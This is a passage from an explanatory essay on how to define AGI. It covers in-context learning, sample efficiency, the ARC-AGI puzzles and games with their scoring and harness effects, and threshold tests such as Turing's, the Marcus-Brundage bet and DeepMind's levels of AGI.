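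Here $a^{\top}$ is $a$ written as a row, so $(W\delta)\,a^{\top}$ is a table of the same shape as $W$. If these are single numbers, with $W = 3$, $a = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the layer gives $3 \times (2 + 1) = 9$. Without examples in its input, the layer would need a weight of 4.5 to give 9, because $4.5 \times 2 = 9$, so the examples have the same effect as raising the weight from 3 to 4.5.

But the model never stores the 4.5. When the harness clears the input, $\delta$ becomes zero, and the layer gives $3 \times 2 = 6$ again. The model keeps its general ability to learn from examples but loses everything it learned from these examples, including any corrections the user made.

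In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the result to more realistic networks and to every position in the input, and tested it on simple regression tasks. But the equation doesn't explain why in-context learning is useful, because it holds for any text in the input, including wrong or irrelevant examples. Dherin and colleagues say that the mechanisms of in-context learning are still largely unknown.

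The usefulness must come from the original training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, argues that text from the web contains too many slightly different tasks for a network to learn each one separately. According to the essay, the network lowers its prediction loss more by learning a general method for working out the current task from the preceding text. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

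*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) demonstrates this more cleanly by training a model on sequences that each use a new artificial "language". Memorising the languages was useless because none appeared twice, so the model could improve only by getting better at learning from its input. It could then learn to predict some natural language from context alone, although it had never trained on any. Given numerals, it also learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately.

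### Which kind of learning the definition requires

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and cognition, distinguishes two senses in which a model can be general. Developers may be able to train it to do an immense range of tasks, or it may be able to learn a wide range of things while it is running. He thinks language models are general only in the first sense.

The single-model definition requires a model to learn efficiently, not just to be trainable. Whether a model can be trained on a new task depends as much on the developers and their data as on the model. A chess engine's network design could also learn to play Go if someone retrained it, but that would not make the chess engine an efficient learner. A developer who adds a skill by collecting a million examples and running another round of training has done much of the work that the model should do under this definition.

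It is harder to say whether the model has to retain what it learns while running. The frozen model might need ten examples to learn how a hospital codes its bills. It learns quickly, but it needs those examples again in every conversation, so after 1,000 conversations its users have supplied 10,000, as many as system Y needed. A harness can insert the same ten automatically, so for a small skill the repetition takes little effort. Notes help less with a skill that takes practice, such as reading X-rays.

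Some people with severe amnesia can follow a new argument or pick up a card game in an afternoon and remember nothing of it the next day. They are clearly intelligent, and it would be odd to deny that they learned the game. This suggests that in-context learning is real learning, and that a model that learns this way from a few examples meets at least a weak version of the requirement that AGI learn efficiently.

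The stronger version fits the definition better. "New things" includes trades and sciences that take people years to master, and a model that starts afresh every time can't learn them because each month's learning builds on the last. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) similarly argues that the path to AGI depends on systems that keep improving after deployment, not only on stronger static models. Combined with the one-model condition, the stronger version also requires the model itself to keep what it learns, since storing all the learning in a folder of notes improves the system but not the model.

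### Whether evolution counts as experience

Comparisons between people and models usually start with the amount of data each learns from. A modern language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, far more words than a child could hear. The usual defence of the model is that the child starts with an advantage. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) argues that evolution largely determines what a brain can and can't learn, and so gives people something like a pre-trained model. If so, it is unfair to count all of the model's training but only the last few years of the human's.

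The size of the genome limits this defence. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the human genome as about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and takes two bits to store, so the genome could hold at most about 0.8 gigabytes. GPT-3 takes up 500 to 800 gigabytes, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) estimates that the brain's wiring diagram is at least a million times too complex for the genome to specify directly. The genome instead contains general rules for growing a brain, which the paper describes as a compressed record of regularities in the lives of our ancestors.

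What people inherit also differs in kind from what a language model gets from training. A baby born in Paris and adopted in Tokyo will grow up speaking Japanese, because evolution has given her an ability to learn languages but no knowledge of French. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) uses this point to argue against treating a language model's training as a substitute for evolution, since the model trains on sentences in the languages it will use. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) distinguishes pre-training, which supplies information useful for later tasks, from prior-training, which supplies a better starting point for learning them. The training of most language models seems to do both, while training on the artificial languages comes closer to pure prior-training.

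Evolution's contribution is still large. Hundreds of millions of years of selection went into that 0.8 gigabytes, and a short set of rules can be extremely hard to find. Kotar and Tuckute (2025) imitated this process in a preliminary experiment, described in *Model Connectomes*, with an outer loop for evolution and an inner loop for a single lifetime. A language model that inherited a structure from the outer loop and then trained on only 100 million tokens did as well as or better than two closely matched models on language tasks.

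In Chollet's formula, evolution's contribution belongs under priors, because it was in place before the individual learned anything. The formula adds priors and experience together, so moving a bit of relevant information from one to the other makes little difference. The result depends on how much of the solution a system already has, regardless of the resources used to put it there. Wang also separates evolution from an individual's learning. He counts only changes that happen within one system's lifetime and depend on its own past, whereas evolution produces changes blindly and then keeps those that work.

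Evolution shouldn't count as the individual's experience, but it has to be considered when judging whether training a model from scratch is wasteful compared with raising a child. The single-model definition concerns the narrower question of how well a finished model learns the next thing. The fairest test of this is to give the trained model and an educated adult a task that is new to both, and count the examples each needs from that point. The model's enormous training and the adult's inheritance and schooling are both part of the starting point. If the model starts with more relevant facts and still needs more examples, the adult is the more efficient learner.

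### The frozen model and the quick learner

Whether the frozen model learns efficiently depends on the definition. Chollet's formula has no term for how long a skill lasts, so the model could do well if it learned unfamiliar tasks from a few examples in its input. Wang would probably accept that it adapts during a conversation, but it returns to the same starting state between conversations, which is how he describes ordinary computation. It could not be Bennett's artificial scientist for long, because it would not retain the results of its experiments from one conversation to the next. Under the single-model definition, it can meet the weak version of efficient learning but not the strong one.

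A quick learner meets the condition of learning efficiently almost by definition, provided that it keeps what it learns. It doesn't qualify as an AGI at first because it can do so little, but it might become one by gaining skills as it works. If it loses those skills whenever its input is cleared, it will never be broadly capable, however fast it learns.

An efficient learner must also start with more knowledge than it first appears to have. Ten yes-or-no examples can distinguish between at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible rules, so a learner that reliably finds the right rule from ten such examples must have ruled out nearly all other rules before it saw the first one. It may know nothing about cooking, chess or French, but it needs very good priors about what the world's tasks are like, which is roughly what evolution gives a child.

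## How efficiently present models learn

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to giving a trained model and an adult the same unfamiliar task and measuring how much experience each needs to learn it. Chollet introduced the first set of puzzles in 2019 with the essay that contains his formula. ARC Prize, which now runs the series, released a harder set in March 2025 and replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026.

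### Puzzles with a hidden rule

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Suppose that in the first pair a closed blue outline fills with yellow. The rule might be to fill blue outlines or to fill closed ones. In the second pair, a closed red outline fills and a broken blue one stays empty, so the rule can't depend on colour.

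The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the puzzles need only "Core Knowledge", such as a basic grasp of objects and geometry. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles shouldn't help, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary statistical training. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 set, keeps the format but uses rules with more steps. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for the original set. The designers tested its puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve all of them.

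In 2020 the winner of the first competition solved about 20% of the original puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models improved little on this. Models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on the original set in March 2026. Scores rose once developers let their systems adapt during the test. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples it is given before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, then made progress without changing their weights.

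Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from near zero to about 90% in roughly 14 months. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%. A team from the chip maker Nvidia won that year's competition with a small model that scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 90.4% for Anthropic's model of that name in July 2026.

These scores would be strong evidence of efficient learning if the puzzles had been new to the models in every important respect, but the ARC-AGI-3 paper casts doubt on that. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles. The model would never have seen the private test puzzles, but it would have trained on so many similar ones that the test would require little new learning.

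The paper's evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers, and the prompt doesn't include the name ARC-AGI or the colour each number represents. But the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC-AGI does. This shows that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, which is widely available online, but not that Google deliberately trained it for the test. Either way, outsiders can no longer tell how much of a high score comes from learning during the test rather than from earlier training on such material.

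### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a small game without instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to find out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to get there. In one game, tu93, the screen turns out to be a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols.

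Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". To keep the games distinct, they checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

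Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. These public games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays them. ARC Prize keeps another 55 games for its competition and 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models. It has to send the semi-private games through the companies' servers, so there is a small risk that they leak. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently.

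The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the system takes $a_l$, the level's score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the system doesn't finish scores 0. Squaring makes waste expensive. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets only 1% for the level. The score for a whole game with $n$ levels is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on:

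$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of levels the system finished. The first fraction is a cap, so great speed on early levels can't make up for failure on later ones.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and a system finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. The weighted sum is $1 + 0.5 + 0.1875 = 1.6875$, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives about 11%. The maximum score for finishing only those three levels is 40%. A system can therefore finish more than half the levels and still score only 11% because it learned slowly.

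ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. The baseline number of actions for a level comes from the middle of the group who completed it, which excludes everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level but took 44% more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

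When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under a stricter rule that used the second-best human as the baseline. After ARC Prize revised its paper in April, the best score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two later models. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives the leading results that ARC Prize measured on the semi-private games.

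| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Preserves reasoning | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a run with the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games, but once a leading model had worked out how a game worked, it usually needed about as many actions as a person.

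*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are closely related, because each action gives the player one more piece of experience. But the score counts only moves that change the game, so a model can evaluate thousands of possible moves between two actions without losing points. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's result is therefore evidence of sample efficiency, but not of efficient use of computing power or money.

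Some of the early gap between people and models may also have had little to do with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, with short strings in place of grids. In the text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that scored below 1% on the originals. The copies are inexact because some of the puzzles are spatial, and five games is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that the models were worse at making sense of the grids than at learning rules, much as they were when given Raven's matrices as pictures.

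### What the harness preserves

The difference between Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the harness kept between moves, not from earlier learning, because the model's weights were the same in both runs. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, it replaces older material with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

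The effect was large at every setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort than on the standard harness with maximum effort. On the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning has to put its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

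OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see a list of its past moves with brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and compacting the record instead of deleting moves. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

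A person playing under the standard conditions would forget her thoughts after every move and have only her notes to rely on. Human testers didn't face this handicap, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is still useful because it treats every company's model alike and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

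If testers allow other harnesses, the designers of those harnesses may do some of the learning. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report the settings and their cost. Preserved reasoning and compaction meet that standard because OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

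Scores should be compared only when both models use the same harness. A widely repeated claim, which TNW admits it also made, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a remarkable improvement.

### Practice on similar games

ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, and the hidden ones work differently, which should make the test harder to prepare for than its predecessors. But anyone has been able to study the format since March 2026, and a company can produce as many imitation games as it likes. ARC Prize tries to discount systems that have trained on such imitations, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

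Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public, is the best-documented case. ARC Prize attributed its jump to 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that result with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

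Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though Witness can't show what Anthropic used. The most telling detail is that the model stated the rules before its first move. It had no evidence yet about that particular game, so it must have recognised the type. This is recall rather than learning, though it is useful and people who play a lot of video games do it too.

Heavy practice on similar games would weaken the inference from these scores without destroying it. Suppose a model has trained on a million imitations of the test's games. A hidden game with new mechanics would still require it to explore, discard wrong guesses and plan, and a model that had merely memorised the million would fail. But the score could no longer show that the model would learn equally fast in a field nobody had prepared it for, such as an unfamiliar laboratory technique. Chollet's formula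 adjusts for this by counting relevant practice among a system's priors. The human testers had priors too, since almost all adults in San Francisco, where ARC Prize recruits, have played a video game, but they had not practised on ARC-AGI-3.

A better check is to test the same model on a private set in a different format, as Ning did with Opus 5. The case for a general gain in learning would be much stronger if Astra's lead held up there, but if it shrank, the original lead was probably due to practice.

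ARC Prize says that Astra shows meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. When it launched the games, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can acquire, and the games test only a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Designers made each game short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes. A nurse learning to run a ward, by contrast, has conflicting goals and patients who respond differently to the same treatment, and she may not find out for months whether a decision was right.

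### The words a child hears

A trained model can learn a new game quickly and still have needed a vast amount of data beforehand. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by her tenth birthday. A modern language model may be trained on 20 trillion tokens, which is within the usual range. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 15 trillion words, or roughly 200,000 times as many as the child heard. Even if she grew up in a very talkative home and heard three times as many words, the ratio would be nearly 70,000.

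The child also sees, touches and moves. Counting everything that reaches her eyes would narrow the gap in data between her and a language model, or even reverse it, depending on how much of that signal is useful. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, which suggests that the model's lack of visual input can't explain most of the difference in how much language children and models need.

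Defenders of language models reply that a model's training should be compared with evolution as well as childhood. One way to test this is to count the child's whole genome as text. At four bytes per token, its 0.8 gigabytes equal 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. With the words she has heard, the total is 223 million, and the model still has about 67,000 times as many. The calculation is crude, because a gene may be far more useful than a sentence of the same length, but it suggests that if her inheritance closes the gap, it does so by giving her a good design for learning.

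Kotar and Tuckute gave a network an evolved structure and trained it on 100 million tokens, close to what the child in this example has heard by the age of ten. But the network was far less capable than leading models, so nobody has yet shown that a good starting structure can replace trillions of tokens.

Once trained, Astra needed no more experience than people did on ARC-AGI-3, so the comparison with children is mainly a criticism of how developers train models. A company training a model on a rare language with only a few books in print would still have reason to worry about how much data training takes.

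### Notes, long inputs and changed weights

A model that learns a game in 20 minutes may have forgotten what it learned by the next day. To test continual learning, researchers have to check whether the model still has both the new skill and its older ones.

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights during a test. Nvidia's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 used it with a model of 4 billion weights, which had also trained on artificially generated puzzles. The entry scored 24%, which shows that a small model can benefit from these adjustments. But the competition marks each puzzle separately, so the score doesn't measure whether the adjusted model can still do other tasks or would remember what it learned a week later.

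Experiments with stored notes come closer to measuring retention. Agno, which makes software for building agents, had GPT-5.6 Sol play all 25 public games, then play them again with notes from earlier runs.

| Run | Levels finished (of 183) | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, no earlier notes | 180 | 9,422 | 96.15 |
| First run with notes | 183 | 7,891 | 100 |
| Second run with notes | 179 | 7,601 | 94.81 |
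| Third run with notes | 183 | 7,189 | 100 |

By the last run, the model finished every level and needed 24% fewer actions than at the start, so the notes evidently preserved something useful. But they didn't make the model reliable. The second run with notes finished four fewer levels than the run before it and did slightly worse than the model had without notes. There was only one run of each kind, so the drop could be due to chance or a fault in the notes.

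The first run's 96.15 is far above the 38.3% that OpenAI measured for the same model on the same public games. Agno's harness must have contributed a great deal, and since the games are public, the harness's designers could have studied them. ARC Prize keeps results on the public games off its official leaderboard for this reason. It has also released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying the moves of human players. Notes from earlier runs could work in a similar way, by recording the solution to a level instead of a lesson that carries over to new ones.

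Agno also gave GPT-5.6 Sol's notes to other companies' models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78 and then 96.42, and Grok 4.6 scored 89.31. Agno's scoreboard has no runs of those models without the notes, so the gain is unknown. As the experiment illustrates, another model can read notes immediately, whereas a change to one network's weights is generally useless to a network with a different design.

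A wrong note can keep causing mistakes, because the model rereads it before every later decision. In *Continual Harness*, Seth Karten describes an agent that rates each stored note from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). A separate process revises the notes regularly and whenever the agent loses a game or reaches a new level. For example, the agent might write after one collision that red cells are deadly. If the note had no rating, the agent might avoid red cells for the rest of the game, even though it has to cross one to win. If the note is rated 2, the agent can treat it as a suspicion and test it later.

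Notes can also hold more than facts. With the standard harness, Astra invented a shorthand in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carried nothing and faced west. In another harness, PRO-LONG, the model could write and run programs. When it played tu93, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then others to fight and to predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen. A saved program can preserve a procedure that would be tedious to follow from written instructions. ARC Prize warns that such results should be credited to the model and its tools together, because human testers had no scratch pad or tool for running code.

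A longer input is the simplest substitute for memory, since the harness only has to keep everything. This works until the input is full. Deleting the oldest material then removes whatever the model learned first, which in a game is often how the controls work. Compaction summarises the material instead, but the summary can leave out a detail that matters later. According to OpenAI, a nearly full input can slightly impair a model's performance even before anything is lost.

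For an hour-long task whose rules someone could write down, notes and long inputs seem to substitute for lasting changes to the weights. Astra's near-perfect score with the adapter is good evidence of this. However, the experiments with games don't test skills that build up over months. A person who has finished 20 puzzle games usually finds the next one easier, even if she remembers none of the solutions. An extension of Agno's experiment could look for a similar effect by letting a model keep notes on one set of games and then giving it a different set.

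## Definitions by chosen tasks, levels of skill and economic value

Whether a system meets a threshold definition of AGI depends only on how well it performs. Researchers set the threshold by choosing tasks, by comparing the system's skill with people's, or by the economic value of the work it could do. These definitions suit people who mainly need the work done. An employer who needs a report, for example, has little reason to care whether the system that writes it learns through notes or through changes to its weights.

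### Chosen tasks

Alan Turing proposed the oldest of these tests in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, though people have often used it as a pass mark.

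The judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, so nobody can prepare a machine for a known set of questions. But the result depends on how easy the judge is to fool. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that in practice the test often shows more about the judge's gullibility than about the machine's intelligence, and that modern language models pass some versions of it. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) records other complaints, including that the test is too focused on language and has no grounding in the physical world. In January 2026 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, proposed a revised "Turing-AGI Test" in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* because he thought the traditional one could not reliably detect AGI.

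Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, claimed in 2005 that human-level AI would necessarily mean that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. His employment test measures progress by the share of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. He hoped to reach the goal with general-purpose systems that people could teach, but a separate machine for every job would also pass the test.

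*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the employment test as more demanding than Goertzel's robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree. It also describes the coffee test, which is based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's 2007 prediction that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Later definitions mostly leave out physical tasks. Mitchell told *Scientific American* that this happened when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

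A more recent list comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they set ten non-physical tasks at three levels of difficulty.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
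| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. A system that could do everything in the first two groups would complete only six tasks, so it would still need two from the last group, which almost no one could do. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight would be strong evidence that a system is general, but they do not present the list as a definition.

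They also rule out using ten completely separate systems, though they allow some tailoring to each task, using about $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A company could probably stay within these rules by fine-tuning a different variant of one base model for each task, but those variants would count as ten models under the one-model condition.

The forecasting site Metaculus demands more unity. Its question about "weakly general AI", which opened in January 2020, asks when someone will first demonstrate such a system. In the early wording of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, this means a "single unified software system" that can do four things:

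- reliably pass a Turing test of the type used for the silver prize in the Loebner competition for chatbots
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are questions about ambiguous pronouns (if a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, what is too big?)
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
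- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

"Unified" means that the system is integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for instance, or describe what it sees during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialised subsystems "cobbled together". It is close to the one-model condition, but it concerns how the finished system behaves and doesn't require joint training. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

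In autumn 2025, the forecasters' central estimate in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027. By late July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus' list of questions was 23 August 2028.

### Training for the list

A short list can be good evidence of general ability if nobody knows in advance what will be on it. Suppose a judge draws ten tasks at random from all the mental tasks people do, and a system must succeed at eight. If it can do a share $p$ of all tasks, its chance of passing is

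$$P = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

Each term is the chance of succeeding at exactly $k$ of the ten tasks. A system that can do half of all tasks passes about 5% of the time, and one that can do 90% passes about 93% of the time, so the test separates the two fairly well.

Once developers know the list, the calculation no longer applies. They can collect examples of the ten tasks and train a system until it does all of them, even if it can do nothing else. Requiring a single model doesn't prevent this, because developers could fine-tune one language model on Winograd schemas, mathematics problems and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same weights would handle all of these tasks, and the model could talk about its answers, so it might well meet the Metaculus criteria. But it would be no better than before at any other task, and fine-tuning might have made it worse.

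Even without such deliberate training, developers may have an advantage if they can see the questions. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had solved more than a quarter of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the data while it developed o3, which may explain part of the result. The article also says that a system with enough computing power can sometimes generate every possible answer to a puzzle and select the best fit.

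A model that does well on an exam may also do poorly on the job. David Rein of METR told Science News that passing the bar exam or medical boards does little to guarantee expert performance in messy, real-world conditions. At the time, language models still often invented material in legal briefs, and they did far worse than doctors in tests that imitated real medical practice. Those failures are more than a year old, but caution is still warranted because an exam tests only part of what a lawyer or doctor does.

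The limit on SAT exams in the Metaculus question is one way to discourage such preparation, but outsiders can't easily check whether a system meets it. Morris and colleagues recommend a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks. Under their proposal, if a system fails at something people can typically do, that is enough to show it is not an AGI at a given level. To reach that level, a system has to pass most of the benchmark, including tasks its developers have never seen. New questions help less if they keep a familiar format, as games made to imitate ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

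### Levels of skill

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define AGI by degrees instead of a single test. Each row of their grid is a level of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The two columns show generality, the range of tasks on which the system reaches that level. The "narrow" column covers a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the "general" column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

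| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
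| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, programs are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, most people know no Welsh, so a program that correctly translated a few simple sentences into Welsh would outperform more than 99% of people, but it might rank near the bottom among those who speak the language. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd defends the comparison with skilled adults by pointing out that employers don't hire people at random for most jobs.

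To reach a level in the general column, a system must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The language models of September 2023 were Competent at a few, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. Morris and colleagues therefore classified them as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which nobody had yet achieved, came closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

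*Levels of AGI* does not specify how many tasks count as "most", so the exact boundary between levels is unclear. A model that reaches the median of skilled adults on seven tasks out of ten is Competent if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if it means 90%. The paper suggests that the right figure is very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. It also provides neither a list of tasks for the benchmark nor a method for choosing them, as *AGI Defined*, an article in Ng's newsletter The Batch, points out.

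The first of the six principles behind the grid is to focus on capabilities instead of processes, so a system's level does not depend on how it was trained, whether it thinks like a person or whether it is conscious. This principle directly contradicts the one-model condition. But Morris and colleagues agree with the single-model definition about learning, because they think it is impossible to prepare a system for every use in advance. Their other principles are to require both generality and performance, to leave physical tasks optional, to judge what a system can do whether or not it has been deployed, to test it on tasks that people value in real life, and to describe stages on the way to AGI as well as AGI itself.

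DeepMind took a different approach to measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), which divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Legg worked on both this framework and the earlier grid.

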